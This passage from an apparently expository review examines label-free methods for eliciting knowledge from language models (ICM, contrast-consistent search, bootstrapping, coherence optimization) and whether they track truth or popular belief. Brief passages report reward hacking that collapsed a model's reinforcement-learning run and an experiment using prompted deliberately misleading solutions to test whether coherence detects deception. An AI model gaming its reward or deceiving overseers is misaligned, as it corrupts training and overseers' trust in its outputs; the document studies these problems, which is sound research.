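The method guesses where a solution's first mistake is and puts a plus after each earlier step and a minus after the faulty one. A language model then gives the probability of each mark. If the second step of a three-step solution is wrong, the score for the right guess is the sum of the log probabilities of a plus after step one and a minus after step two. The method scores many solutions together in one prompt, so the marks on earlier solutions serve as examples for later ones. It then trains a reward model to choose marks that score well.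 As with ICM, giving every solution the same label could produce a misleadingly high score, so the method needs a correction to prevent this.

The label-free reward model was better at locating the first mistake in a solution than the same language model judging solutions one by one. On a set of olympiad problems, it scored 42.7 against 29.4 on a measure that combines accuracy on faulty and correct solutions. When choosing the best of eight solutions, it was right 60.1% of the time on average, compared with 60.0% for an otherwise identical reward model trained on human labels.

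In reinforcement learning with the human-marked reward model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B collapsed through reward hacking in fewer than 50 iterations. With the label-free reward model, it completed training without signs of hacking and reached 82.9% on MATH-500, compared with 80.1% for training on correct final answers. On the more general Qwen2.5-7B, both reward models were eventually hacked. Gadetsky and colleagues have not fully explained the difference. If the difference holds up, removing human labels can make a reward harder to exploit, which is useful whether or not the model tracks the truth.

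These scores come from checking against known answers, so they avoid the problem of the human-trained judge. As with GSM8K, though, they provide little evidence about shared human error. The language model that supplied the probabilities had never been trained on marks for individual steps, but it had been instruction-tuned, so other human guidance may have influenced its judgements. Every model in the reinforcement-learning experiments belonged to the Qwen family, and the main comparison had no random-reward run to show how much these models would have improved anyway.

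## Ablations and replications

ICM gives a base model examples of the task, consistency rules, its own earlier predictions, and labels chosen to be mutually predictable. Researchers use ablations to find out which of these produce the gains, removing or replacing one and leaving the rest unchanged.

### Equally accurate labels that work less well

Wen and colleagues first tested whether Llama models tolerate noisy labels, in which case any mostly correct labels would work as well as gold labels. They made a second set of labels, as accurate as ICM's but with the errors placed at random, and used each set as examples in a prompt. The ICM labels always led to substantially higher accuracy. Wen and colleagues suspect that the ICM labels fit the model's own understanding of the task better.

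That explanation suggests that a model trained on ICM's labels will probably repeat their errors. If two sets of labels contain the same number of errors, the difference in results must come from which items are wrong. Suppose a prompt has 160 labelled claims, 16 of them wrong. If the errors are random, they conflict with what the model would infer from the other labels, which makes the task less clear. If all 16 are claims about home remedies that the model would have mislabelled the same way, all 160 labels match its own predictions. It then does well on new claims about other subjects but mislabels new claims about home remedies. ICM's errors are probably more like the home remedy errors. Nobody has reported whether the test errors of a model trained on ICM's labels resemble the errors in those labels.

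Random errors would probably do less harm in a larger experiment, where they can cancel out, as they did in the reinforcement-learning experiments by Wilson and colleagues. They can't cancel out much in a prompt with at most 160 examples. With fine-tuning on thousands of examples, the randomly corrupted labels might work as well as ICM's or better, but Wen and colleagues compared them only in prompts.

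### The same effect when the gold labels are opinions

Mahbub, Pei and Feng (2026), in *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment*, repeated the comparison with six models and four datasets. Feng also coauthored the original ICM paper. The study used a base model to produce the ICM labels and put the labelled items into prompts for the chat version of the same model. ICM's labels beat equally accurate but less coherent ones in 23 of the 24 combinations. The exception involved a small model whose results were all near chance.

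The size of the effect is less certain. Mahbub and colleagues describe a gain of roughly eight points on GlobalOpinionQA, a dataset of survey questions put to people in 13 countries. But the results they list for the four parts of the test data average 71.7% for ICM and 67.0% for the less coherent labels, a gain of 4.7 points, and one part showed no difference.

The content of the items matters more for the question of imitation. A typical item claims that most people from Brazil would say women should have equal rights with men, and the gold label depends on the most common answer in the survey. The model therefore has to say what a group of people would say, as a human simulator does. ICM matched gold labels on this task too, and coherent labels had the same kind of advantage as on mathematics problems. That advantage can't show that a model has found the truth, because it also appears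 when the model has found a group's opinion.

For Nigerian opinions, more coherent labels were less accurate. ICM gave no significant improvement there, which Mahbub and colleagues attribute to sparse or biased training text. In each of the four parts of the data, they then took the question whose label the model was least confident about, fixed that label to the real survey answer, and ran the search again. Test accuracy rose by about 33 points to 70%, while the coherence score fell. The experiment is small and used a single random seed, and fixing the labels of four randomly chosen questions instead gave an accuracy of only 42%.

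Coherent examples also made the chat model more consistent. When Mahbub and colleagues asked separately about a survey question's two opposite answers, the model accepted exactly one of them more often with ICM's examples than with gold ones. But consistency did not guarantee accuracy, since the base model without examples was highly consistent on GlobalOpinionQA but right only 54% of the time.

### Wrong starting labels and missing rules

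ICM begins with about eight random labels, which could all be wrong by chance. Wen and colleagues tested this on TruthfulQA with the 8-billion-parameter Llama, starting the search from random, entirely wrong or gold labels. Entirely wrong labels lowered accuracy moderately. Random labels led to about the same average accuracy as gold labels, with slightly more variation between runs.

The search can evidently recover from a bad start, since it returns to earlier labels and can change them. A good start seems to help little, because eight correct labels led to about the same average as eight random ones. The final labels therefore depend mostly on what the model can easily predict. If a developer started the search with a few correct answers that contradicted a popular misconception, later steps could well reverse them, although nobody has tried this.

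Removing the consistency rules made the results moderately worse on TruthfulQA, but on Alpaca the search almost always gave every item the same label. This is likely because the base model can already partly distinguish true TruthfulQA claims from false ones, so sensible labels are easy to predict from one another. On Alpaca it starts at 50% accuracy, and identical labels may be the easiest pattern for it to find.

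Wen and colleagues conclude that mutual predictability is the most important term in the formula, because dropping the rules often leaves the best result unchanged and mainly makes collapse more likely. But on Alpaca, mutual predictability alone was nearly useless. Their ablations also do not include the most direct test of the claim, which would be to remove mutual predictability and keep everything else.

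### Getting most of the gain without the search

Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues built several such versions. They tested random labels, enforced consistency, bootstrapping and a preference for confident predictions, separately and in combination, without ever computing mutual predictability. To compare methods, they used the share of the gap to gold labels that each one recovers:

share recovered = (method − unaided model) / (gold labels − unaided model)

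On GSM8K, for example, the unaided base model answered about 51% of problems correctly. Four examples with random labels raised its accuracy to about 61%, and gold examples raised it to about 68%. The random labels produced 10 of the 17 points gained with gold examples, or 59%.

A random label contains no information about the right answer or what people think it is, but the examples still show the model what kind of item it will see and that it should reply "True" or "False". On TruthfulQA, four randomly labelled examples added about 13 points. On Alpaca, the benchmark on which ICM beat human labels, a single example with a random label came within one point of prompts with gold labels, so correct labels made little difference there.

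If random labels help mainly by showing the format, they should do little for a chat model, which is already trained to answer questions. Mahbub and colleagues' results on GlobalOpinionQA fit this, since randomly labelled examples lowered the chat model's accuracy only slightly, from 63.9% to 61.4%.

Enforcing consistency adds information that random labels lack. For each GSM8K training question, Shrivastava and colleagues found the solution that the model rated most likely to be correct. If the model rated it more likely true than false, they marked it and every solution that reached the same number true, and the rest false. Otherwise they marked all the solutions false. Fine-tuning on the unaided model's predictions, corrected in this way, was almost as good as fine-tuning on gold labels for GSM8K and Alpaca, but not for TruthfulQA.

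Their bootstrapping procedure for prompts is also simple:

1. The base model labels a random set of training items with no examples.
2. Eight of those predictions, half of them "True" and half "False", become the examples in a prompt for labelling a new set of items.
3. The new predictions become the examples, up to 128 of them, in the prompt for the test items.

On TruthfulQA, each round brought accuracy closer to the level reached with gold examples. Accuracy on GSM8K took two rounds to improve much. More rounds or more examples added at most one or two points.

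Shrivastava and colleagues also suspected that ICM benefits from labelling easy items first. To imitate this, they kept only the 64 most confident "True" and 64 most confident "False" predictions from each batch of 512. This helped on TruthfulQA after one round, but after further rounds it was not much better than ordinary bootstrapping.

The best combination was bootstrapping with the consistency rules applied after each round. In the fine-tuning version, the model labelled 512 items, trained on them, and then labelled the next 512. The ranges below are across benchmarks.

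| Share of the gap to gold labels recovered | Prompting | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts with random labels | 53–93% | 62–96% |
| Bootstrapping with enforced consistency | 83–100% | 91–99% |

In the fine-tuning column, the first row refers to training on predictions the model made after seeing randomly labelled examples. The training labels themselves were not random.

The simpler methods are also much faster. Bootstrapping with up to 128 examples took about 40 minutes to label 1,000 items, while ICM took hours to label about a quarter as many.

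### Thirty thousand examples

GSM8K and Alpaca have more than ten times as many labelled training items as Wen and colleagues used. When Shrivastava and colleagues increased the training sets from about 2,000 to about 30,000 items, accuracy with gold labels rose by about ten points. Most of the label-free methods did not improve, and some collapsed to between 50% and 55% accuracy within one or two passes through the data. Labelling everything once, before training, prevented the collapse, but the methods that used examples still did no better than with the small training sets. Reinforcement learning experiments by He and colleagues showed a similar limit.

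Shrivastava and colleagues think larger training runs teach the model something new, while small ones mostly bring out what it can already do. The new knowledge is presumably about mathematics on GSM8K, but on Alpaca it may be about the annotators, whose preferences the labels record.

The Alpaca result also fits the suggestion that ICM beat human labels there because the crowd labels were noisy and too few. A ten-point gain is several times ICM's published lead, so human labels probably work better than ICM once there are enough of them. The comparison is indirect because nobody has run ICM on 30,000 items, and ICM might improve with more data even though the simpler methods did not.

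Alizadeh and colleagues came closest to such a test. They used ICM to label 4,000 moral judgements from the Norm Bank and trained a reward model on them. They used this model to label the rest of the roughly 199,000 training items, then trained a final reward model on the full set. The final model agreed with held-out human judgements 71.3% to 75.4% of the time, close to the rate for its human-supervised counterpart. However, ICM had labelled only a small fraction of the data, and the final model was less accurate than ICM's own labels had been on a smaller sample.

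### Reruns that collapsed

Shrivastava and colleagues also tried to reproduce ICM itself with Wen and colleagues' released code. On Alpaca, label accuracy rose to about 75% and then fell to about 46%, worse than guessing, before the search had finished a batch of 256 items. On the blog-author task, accuracy reached about 65% and drifted down to about 60%. Wen and colleagues confirmed that they had used the same settings. Other researchers told Shrivastava and colleagues of similar problems.

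Stopping the Alpaca run at 75% would have produced a good result, but a developer without correct labels can't tell when accuracy has peaked. Shrivastava and colleagues therefore did not report the best point of each run as ICM's score.

Other attempts have succeeded, including the original coauthor's replication on a Claude model. Alizadeh et al. and Mahbub et al. also got useful labels from ICM on other datasets. Mahbub et al. ran each search from several random starting points and kept the highest-scoring labels. This selection requires no correct answers and may have filtered out some failed runs. It would not help if the collapsed labels scored higher than good ones, which can happen when every item gets the same label. The cause of the failed reruns is still unknown.

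### The stray space and the grouped answers

The stray space at the end of the released prompts makes the simpler methods hard to compare with ICM. Shrivastava and colleagues removed it for their own experiments but could not rerun ICM without it, so they used ICM's published figures. Their simple methods therefore had a better prompt than ICM, and ICM might be further ahead of them with the corrected prompt.

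The space may also have affected the comparison between ICM's labels and equally accurate random ones, because it did particular harm to prompts with randomly labelled examples. Labels with random errors may therefore have looked more harmful in Wen and colleagues' experiments than they are. This could partly explain why random errors hurt accuracy there, while in the other experiments a completely random label on Alpaca did almost as well as gold ones. The number of examples probably matters too, since one wrong label misleads a model less than dozens do.

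The flaw in the TruthfulQA rules is more relevant to whether models track the truth. The rules group answers by their gold labels, so they can correct a popular misconception that the model holds.

Suppose a base model imitates popular belief about cracking your knuckles. It gives a probability of 0.9 that the claim about arthritis is true, 0.05 for each of three sillier claims, and 0.1 for the correct answer, that nothing in particular happens. These numbers are invented. The rules put the arthritis claim in one group with the three silly ones and require the opposite label for the correct answer, which leaves two possibilities:

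- Correct answer true, other four false: 2 ln 0.1 + 3 ln 0.95 = −4.8
- Correct answer false, other four true: 2 ln 0.9 + 3 ln 0.05 = −9.2

A search that adds up log probabilities picks the first set of labels, so all five labels are correct even though the model rates the myth as true. The three silly claims outweigh the arthritis claim only because the gold labels put them in the same group.

The outcome depends on how a program enforces the rule. In their own experiments on this dataset, Shrivastava and colleagues marked a group as true if it contained the single answer that the model rated most likely. In the knuckle example, that answer is the arthritis claim, so all five labels would be wrong.

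The leak is unlikely to explain most of ICM's score on TruthfulQA. When Wen and colleagues removed the rules, which also removed the leak, the results became only moderately worse. Bootstrapping without any rules also came close to the accuracy of gold examples. But a moderate loss matters on this benchmark, because the affected items could be the ones where people are wrong. Neither group has published separate results for those items.

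### Whether mutual predictability carries the result

Fabien Roger is a coauthor of both the ICM paper and the study by Shrivastava and colleagues. When the ICM paper came out, he commented on the forum post by Wen and colleagues that a similar idea worked with probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations. He looked for the consistent set of labels that a probe could best predict on held-out items. With 100 unlabelled training items, this method did almost as well as a probe trained on correct labels on most of the simple datasets he tried.

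He later added a note saying he was "more skeptical that mutual predictability is load-bearing" after follow-up work by researchers he was mentoring. Contrast-consistent search, the older method by Burns, Ye and colleagues, had worked about as well as his new probe. Shrivastava and colleagues explain that both methods look for a direction in the activations that separates true from false items by a wide margin. On datasets where truth stands out clearly, many methods of this kind will find that direction.

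Wen and colleagues do not appear to have replied publicly. Their revised paper still calls mutual predictability the most important term and does not discuss the simpler methods. It came out in January 2026, the same month as the study by Shrivastava and colleagues. Later work by Mahbub and colleagues comes closest to a defence. It shows that coherent labels are better than incoherent ones of equal accuracy, but it does not compare ICM with bootstrapping, so it doesn't show that the search is necessary.

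The two sets of findings are compatible, because bootstrapping can make labels mutually predictable as a side effect. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* treats bootstrapping and ICM as related ways to pursue the same goal. On that view, Shrivastava and colleagues have shown that the computationally intensive search is mostly unnecessary, but coherence may still explain much of the improvement. The random-label result is harder to explain this way, because random labels are not coherent at all and still recovered more than half of the gap.

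### What it means to match gold labels

Training a base model on about 2,000 gold labels mostly teaches it which task to do. Shrivastava and colleagues conclude that closing most of the performance gap to a model trained on so few labels is "not a very high bar" on benchmarks like Alpaca and GSM8K. A method that clears this bar has elicited an ability that was already easy to elicit.

A model that imitates popular belief needs the same help with the task format as one that tracks the truth. Suppose again that a consensus simulator and a truth-tracker both score 50% on a benchmark before they learn the task format and 90% after. A few randomly labelled examples raise both to 75%, and bootstrapping with consistency rules raises both to 90%. If training on 2,000 gold labels also gives 90%, the method has recovered the whole gap for both models, even though the simulator still repeats every popular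 misconception it started with.

Training on gold labels didn't remove the misconceptions in this example either. That may be realistic for small training sets, which seem to add little to what a model has already learned. If so, the model trained on gold labels and the model trained without them would share most of their errors, and we couldn't tell from their equal scores where those errors came from.

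Shrivastava and colleagues see no strong reason to expect their techniques to elicit superhuman knowledge from very powerful models, because the techniques may fail where human beliefs are consistent, salient and wrong. Canavan and colleagues suggest that earlier evaluations may have overstated how well such methods work because they used idealized datasets. Even on the blog-author task, where the base model clearly knew more than the annotators, later measurements showed that there was very little for any of these methods to elicit.

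## What theory says a coherence objective selects

Collin Burns, who led the work on contrast-consistent search and later coauthored the ICM paper, gave the main argument for hope in 2022. He argued that truth has a structure that few other features of a language model share. For example, if a statement is true, its negation is false. A search for features that obey such rules should find only a few. In a capable enough model, these would include what people would say and what the model itself represents as true. Burns expected that one to three bits of additional information would be enough to choose among them. He thought that needing even ten bits, enough to pick out one of 1,024 candidates, would not make the problem much harder.

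He also suggested that a developer might get those bits by asking questions that nobody can answer. On such questions, a feature that represents human opinion should be close to 50–50, while the model's own belief could still be confident, so the developer could keep the confident candidate.

But a model of human opinion can be just as confident when people are wrong. In the vault example, people watching the footage are sure the diamond is safe because they think they have seen everything relevant. Burns proposes using only questions on which people have no real opinion. That would rule out a feature for the general public's beliefs, but not for the beliefs of everyone a model might imitate. Most people have no view on how the planets affect a particular marriage, but an astrologer does, so a feature for astrologers' beliefs would pass the test.

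In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) doubt that only a few of the sets of beliefs a language model represents would satisfy a coherence objective. A model can predict internet text better if it represents the beliefs of political groups, cultures, famous people and believers in various superstitions. Those beliefs can be as consistent as the truth, so adding more consistency rules would not rule them out.

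A long list of candidates may be less of a problem than it seems, since twenty well-chosen yes-or-no tests are enough to identify one among about a million. It is harder to find checkable questions on which the truth differs from what a well-informed writer would say.

The model's own belief might also be missing from the list. Burns expected future models to have such a belief, because if a model is shown a series of correct answers to questions beyond human knowledge, it can best predict the next answer by working out what is correct. But he guessed that the models of the time represented only something like what a person would call true. If so, even a perfect search of those models could not have found a separate belief.

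### Contrast-consistent search

Contrast-consistent search was the first serious attempt to put this argument into practice. Burns and colleagues write each question twice, once followed by "Yes" and once by "No", and record the model's activations for both versions. They subtract the average activation of all the "Yes" versions from each "Yes" version, and do the same for "No", so that the difference between the two words doesn't dominate. They then train a probe that gives each version a probability of being true, *p*⁺ for "Yes" and *p*⁻ for "No". Training minimizes this loss, averaged over the questions:

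L = [*p*⁺ − (1 − *p*⁻)]² + min(*p*⁺, *p*⁻)²

The first term penalizes probabilities that do not add up to 1. On its own, it would allow the probe to answer 50–50 to everything, so the second term penalizes a lack of confidence. The table gives some possible results for the question "Are cats mammals?"

| *p*⁺ | *p*⁻ | Consistency term | Confidence term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
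| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last row is a confident claim that cats are not mammals, and its loss is as low as that of the correct answer.

Across ten datasets and five models, the method averaged 71.2% accuracy, compared with 67.2% for asking the models directly. Burns and colleagues also put wrongly answered questions in front of each prompt to mislead the models. The accuracy of one model's direct answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the probe's accuracy stayed above 80%, so the probe was evidently not just copying the errors in the prompt. But widespread misconceptions come from the training text, and this experiment did not test whether the probe could avoid them.

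### A proof that any answers will do

Farquhar and colleagues proved that the loss does not single out truth. Take any yes-or-no property of a question, *h*, such as whether it has an even number of letters. Let the probe set *p*⁺ = *h* and *p*⁻ = 1 − *h*, where *h* is 1 for an even number and 0 for an odd one. The consistency term is then

[*h* − (1 − (1 − *h*))]² = 0

The confidence term is also zero, because either *h* or 1 − *h* is zero. "Are cats mammals?" has 14 letters, so this probe labels it "Yes". It would also label any false claim with an even number of letters "Yes", and still have the lowest possible loss.

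A second theorem covers probes that are less than certain. It shows that any probe has a counterpart with the same loss and whatever answers we choose, after a small correction to the confidence term, which in its original form slightly favours low probabilities. To build the counterpart, we replace both probabilities with 1 minus their value wherever the probe's answer differs from the one we want. For example, *p*⁺ = 0.9 and *p*⁻ = 0.2 become 0.1 and 0.8, which changes the answer from "Yes" to "No". The probabilities are as inconsistent as before, since their sum moves from 1.1 to 0.9 and both are 0.1 away from 1. The corrected confidence term also stays the same, so the total loss does not change.

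These theorems show that such probes exist, not that training finds them. A linear probe may be unable to count letters from a model's activations. Farquhar and colleagues say that the result depends on which feature is most prominent, which can vary with the prompt, the model and the training algorithm. That feature could be knowledge, but neither the loss nor the subtraction step guarantees it. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) points out that removing the difference between "Yes" and "No" leaves the next most salient feature, which need not be knowledge. In experiments, Farquhar and colleagues found probes that followed a distracting feature instead of knowledge.

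### What mutual predictability adds

Wen and colleagues accept that many prominent features satisfy logical consistency, and they introduced mutual predictability to address this. Mutual predictability does remove arbitrary features. A base model given a hundred claims labelled by whether they have an even number of letters will probably not detect the pattern, so it will predict the next label no better than chance.

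Popular belief is different, because a base model's training data contains a great deal about it. In an example with invented numbers, ICM has to label 100 statements. Each label has a predictability of 0.95 if the labels follow popular belief, 0.90 if they follow the truth, and 0.50 if they follow letter count. None of the three sets of labels contains a contradiction, and α, the weight on predictability, is 50.

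| Labels follow | Probability per label | Sum of log probabilities | Contradictions | ICM score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Popular belief | 0.95 | −5.1 | 0 | −256 |
| Truth | 0.90 | −10.5 | 0 | −527 |
| Number of letters | 0.50 | −69.3 | 0 | −3,466 |

Truth scores far higher than the letter count on mutual predictability, but popular belief beats truth by about 270 points. Lowering α would shrink this gap without changing the order, because neither set has a contradiction to penalize. More data would widen the gap, to about 2,700 points with 1,000 statements and the same probabilities.

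Even if popular belief had contradictions, they would not help much. If the 100 statements formed 50 opposing pairs and popular belief contradicted itself on every pair, the penalty would be 100 points, still well short of 270. The search would try to repair those contradictions but would choose the repairs by the same score.

A few verified labels could change the result. Suppose a developer fixes the correct labels for two statements on which popular belief is wrong. A set of labels that follows popular belief everywhere else now includes two to which the model assigns only 5% probability each, and the whole set's total log probability falls to −11.0, just below the −10.5 for the true labels. One fixed label would not be enough. This calculation ignores how the fixed labels would affect the model's other predictions, but it fits Burns's idea that a little information could help a lot. Mahbub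 and colleagues' experiment on Nigerian opinions also showed a large gain from fixing a handful of well-chosen labels. But the developer has to know which popular beliefs are wrong, and the method is meant for questions where people may not know that.

Nobody has measured whether popular belief or truth is more predictable on a real set of cases where the two differ. Truth could well be more predictable in arithmetic, where one rule determines every sum and people make many different mistakes, while popular belief could be more predictable in folk medicine.

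ICM is also more exposed to human opinion than contrast-consistent search in one respect. Burns considered a base model's outputs unsupervised only in a weak sense, because they predict what people would say, so contrast-consistent search reads activations instead. ICM computes mutual predictability entirely from output probabilities, which the earlier method was designed to avoid.

### Reversing every label

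A set of labels and its exact opposite satisfy consistency rules for comparisons equally well, because the rules only require opposing claims to get different labels. If two opposing claims have labels *y* and *y*′, reversing them gives 1 − *y* and 1 − *y*′, which differ whenever *y* and *y*′ do. A reward model that prefers the worse response in every pair is therefore as consistent as one that always prefers the better response.

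Some other rules do distinguish a labelling from its reverse. If three solutions to a math problem end in three different numbers, at most one can be correct. Reversing a labelling with one true and two false solutions would label two of them true, which breaks the rule.

Contrast-consistent search has the same symmetry as comparisons, as the two rows with zero loss show. Burns and colleagues tried both directions on the test questions and reported the better score, which uses one bit of information from the correct answers. They suggest that statements joined by "and" could supply this bit without labels. If half of all statements are true and we join them in random pairs, a quarter of the pairs are true, while the reversed labels would mark three quarters of them true. This would distinguish truth from its opposite but not from popular belief, because people who hold a false belief also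 use "and" correctly.

ICM gets its direction from the wording of the task and what the base model associates with it, as in the example of lying and honesty.

### Coherence as description length

Qiu, Ismail, He and Feng offer a more optimistic theory in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*. They consider complete sets of answers, with one answer to each question, and define a set's coherence as the logarithm of its joint probability under a prior, which is usually a pretrained model:

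coherence = log₂ p(answer 1) + log₂ p(answer 2 | answer 1) + log₂ p(answer 3 | answers 1 and 2) + …

In their example, a model thinks there is a 30% chance that a person has mayonnaise on both burgers and chips. It gives a 17.5% chance to mustard on burgers with ketchup on chips, and the same to each of three other combinations without mayonnaise. If each food is considered separately, mustard is more likely than mayonnaise on burgers (35% against 30%), and ketchup is more likely than mayonnaise on chips. But the most coherent pair of answers is mayonnaise on both. Optimizing for coherence can therefore select answers that are not the most likely individually, because they fit together better. This could recover a true answer that looks unlikely on its own, or it could select an unusual but well-organized worldview.

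The negative of coherence is a description length, the number of bits needed to write down the answers in a code based on the prior, so the most coherent set of answers is the one with the shortest description. If the probabilities in the example of 100 statements were the successive terms in the coherence sum, the labels that follow popular belief would take 7.4 bits and the true labels 15.2.

ICM's mutual predictability instead conditions each label on all the others, not only the earlier ones. Qiu and colleagues argue that the two measures usually agree when there are many questions, because a few more examples then make little difference to each prediction.

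The direction of the labels may be an exception. Suppose a model assigns 99% probability to a list using "True" and "False" normally and 1% to the list reversing them, and predicts each label with 90% probability given the scheme. For 100 labels, the normal set has a joint probability 99 times that of the reversed set, an advantage of 6.6 bits. Mutual predictability scores the two sets almost equally, because each label is predicted from the other 99, which already show which scheme is in use. Qiu and colleagues mention a similar dispute in philosophy about whether beliefs that support each other are circular.

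ICM starts with only a few labels, so the model's prior can determine early on which way the labeling goes. That may be why entirely wrong starting labels did limited harm on TruthfulQA.

### The theorem and its assumptions

The main result, Theorem 5.5, is about learning from *N* labelled examples together with unlabelled ones. The learner picks the set of answers with the highest accuracy on the labelled examples, minus a penalty that grows with description length under a prior P. Let Q be any distribution over complete sets of answers, and let δ be the probability that the guarantee fails. For a small enough δ, and leaving out a correction that disappears in the limit, the theorem says that

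accuracy ≥ E_Q[accuracy] − √(2 log₂(1/δ) / *N*) − √(2 / (*N* log₂(1/δ))) · (H[Q] + KL[Q‖P])

E_Q[accuracy] is the average accuracy of answer sets drawn from Q. H[Q] is the entropy of Q, and KL[Q‖P] is the number of extra bits needed to describe draws from Q with a code designed for P. The paper states the theorem with a plus sign before the entropy, but its proof gives the minus sign used here. The slip doesn't affect the conclusion, because only the KL term depends on the prior. The guarantee is therefore strongest when P is as close as possible to Q. Qiu and colleagues take Q to be the data-generating distribution, or a sharpened version of it, and conclude that a pretrained language model is the best prior available.

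Making δ "small enough" is a demanding condition, because log₂(1/δ) must be much larger than the description length of the answers. The true labels in the example take 15.2 bits. If "much larger" means ten times, log₂(1/δ) is 152, and the first subtracted term alone exceeds 1 unless *N* is above 304. The theorem would then guarantee nothing about 100 statements unless someone supplied more than three labels for each.

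Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem shows only which prior maximizes a lower bound, not that coherence is the best method in practice. They point out that anyone could subtract something from a valid lower bound and find a method that is optimal for the new bound. They have not compared coherence with other penalties in an experiment.

ICM has no labelled examples. To cover that case, Qiu and colleagues rely on a conjecture that a pretrained model already encodes the examples it learned from, so maximizing coherence under that model also rewards agreement with those examples. Their argument starts from the fact that the joint probability of old and new answers equals the probability of the old ones times that of the new ones given the old, and that the same holds with old and new swapped. New answers that follow well from the old ones therefore also tend to make the old ones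 more predictable. Getting from there to accuracy requires two approximations that Qiu and colleagues do not prove.

### When self-improvement should fail

Qiu and colleagues consider the objection that a coherence objective could select a conspiracy theory. They reply that most such theories contradict the pretraining text and so start with low coherence. This is a good answer for beliefs that most writers reject, but it does not cover mistakes that most writers share.

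They also say the search can succeed only if the true set of answers has a shorter description than the average set drawn from the prior. Otherwise, the search may settle on answers that are coherent but false. The true answer does not have to be the most likely one for every question.

But the condition does not seem sufficient, because a search for maximum coherence selects the most coherent set, not just one that is more coherent than average. Suppose sets drawn from the prior take 40 bits on average, the true set takes 15.2, and popular belief takes 7.4. The true set meets the condition, but popular belief is still the most coherent. Labelled examples could correct this if they included enough cases where truth and popular belief disagree. With coherence alone, the true set would have to be more coherent than popular belief.

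The theory also predicts failure when there are too many unlabelled questions relative to the relevant supervised examples. A model may have read millions of pages of school mathematics but very little about a narrow technical subject. A search over thousands of questions on that subject could then settle on answers that support each other but are false, because the model has read too little to rule them out.

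### Three experiments on coherence and truthfulness

In the experiment most relevant to honesty, Qiu and colleagues had GPT-5 write honest and deliberately misleading solutions to difficult applied mathematics problems, in groups of about five related questions. A model with 0.6 billion parameters, far too weak to follow the mathematics, then scored the solutions in two ways. The misleading solutions scored higher on how probable their text was, but the honest ones scored higher on how much the solutions in a group helped to predict one another.

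This probably worked because invented errors have little in common. Honest solutions to related problems share methods and intermediate results, while each misleading one needs its own false step. A shared misconception would behave more like an honest method, because the same false idea would recur across solutions and make them easier to predict. Qiu and colleagues caution that the deception came from a prompt and may not resemble deception that arises naturally.

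A second experiment used coherence to improve answers. A model with one billion parameters answered 100 GSM8K questions, then repeatedly revised most of its answers, using the rest as examples. Over 40 rounds, average accuracy rose from 24.9% to 35.6%. Accuracy in each run's best round averaged 45.9%, but choosing that round requires the correct answers. On 200 new questions, accuracy rose from about 30% to 40%. To reduce the risk of collapse, Qiu and colleagues drew half of the revisions from the original prompt. As with other results on school mathematics, the questions involved few popular misconceptions.

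The third experiment by Qiu and colleagues compared base models with chat models as priors. They used each prior to score the coherence of eight chat models' answers to open-ended research questions, then compared the scores with those models' ratings on LMArena. As the priors grew larger, scores from base-model priors came to match the ratings better than scores from chat-model priors. LMArena ratings come from users voting for the response they prefer, so the result shows that coherence can predict human preferences, as a good human simulator would. The paper instead describes the result as agreement between coherence and truthfulness.

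A smaller demonstration in the appendix shows that coherence can change a model's style. Claude 3.5 Haiku answered twelve science questions and four emotional ones, then revised its answers for 2,048 rounds. The science answers gradually took on the style of the emotional ones, until an explanation of photosynthesis began with "A sacred invitation". Qiu and colleagues say they chose this setup partly because it showed the effect most clearly. The result supports their view that coherence draws a model towards a single persona, but the resulting persona came from only a quarter of the questions and was the worse one for explaining science.

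### The data-generating distribution

Whether the theorem guarantees truth depends on what the data-generating distribution, D, contains. Qiu and colleagues define accuracy as the probability that a chosen answer matches one drawn from D. As a hypothetical example, suppose 70% of the people who write about cracking your knuckles say that it causes arthritis, and a pretrained model has learned that percentage exactly.

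| | D is what people write | D is the truth |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of "It causes arthritis" | 70% | 0% |
| Accuracy of "It does not" | 30% | 100% |
| Extra bits when the model is the prior | 0 | 1.7 |

If D is what people write, a pretrained model is a natural prior, because it learned from a very large sample of D. But "accuracy" then means agreement with writers, and the theorem guarantees good imitation. If D is the truth, "accuracy" has its ordinary meaning, but human text is a biased sample of D. Under the theorem, the best prior would still be the one closest to the truth, but that doesn't show that a pretrained model is close enough. Qiu and colleagues describe pretraining data as the largest and most representative sample of D, which fits the first reading much better than the second.

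The best compression of what people write could still lean towards the truth. People record measurements, dates and the results of things they tried, as well as opinions, and facts about the world explain many of these records at once. Separate mistakes lengthen the description because each needs its own explanation. A preference for short descriptions should therefore remove scattered errors, much as a majority vote does. It has far less effect on a shared misconception, since one false idea can explain many statements.

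Qiu and colleagues argue that new observations eventually expose shared errors. Their example is defences of slavery that conflicted with the idea of universal human rights. People may correct themselves this way over time, but a search over a few thousand benchmark claims adds no observations. Whatever might expose a shared error has to be in the base model already, and it has to outweigh everything the model has learned from people who repeat the error.

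## Stress tests in which another feature competes with truth

Experimenters can test what a label-free method follows by adding a second feature to the data that is unrelated to the correct answer, such as an extra word or a stated opinion. They then score the method's labels separately against the correct answers and the added feature. Features like these are easy to control in an experiment, unlike popular belief.

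### Bananas, sheds and Alice

Farquhar and colleagues ran experiments of this kind in 2023. They had proved that contrast-consistent search could settle on any yes-or-no property, and they wanted to see whether it would do so in practice. They tested it alongside two simpler methods that also read a model's activations. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction along which the activations vary most, and k-means sorts them into two clusters.

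Three methods, contrast-consistent search, PCA and k-means, had to tell positive film reviews from negative ones using the activations of Chinchilla, a DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters. All three did well with ordinary prompts. Farquhar and colleagues then added the word "Banana" to half the prompts, chosen at random, and "Shed" to the others. Accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%, the same as guessing. PCA and k-means sorted the prompts by the added word instead, and so did many of the 50 runs of contrast-consistent search, which differed only in their random starting values. A probe trained on correct labels still worked well, so the activations still contained the answer, but the added word stood out more.

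ICM might also be vulnerable to this. A base model could easily continue a list in which every item with "Banana" is marked true, so labels that follow this pattern would have high mutual predictability. But ICM would first have to find that pattern, and it never found the one in the poems about the sun.

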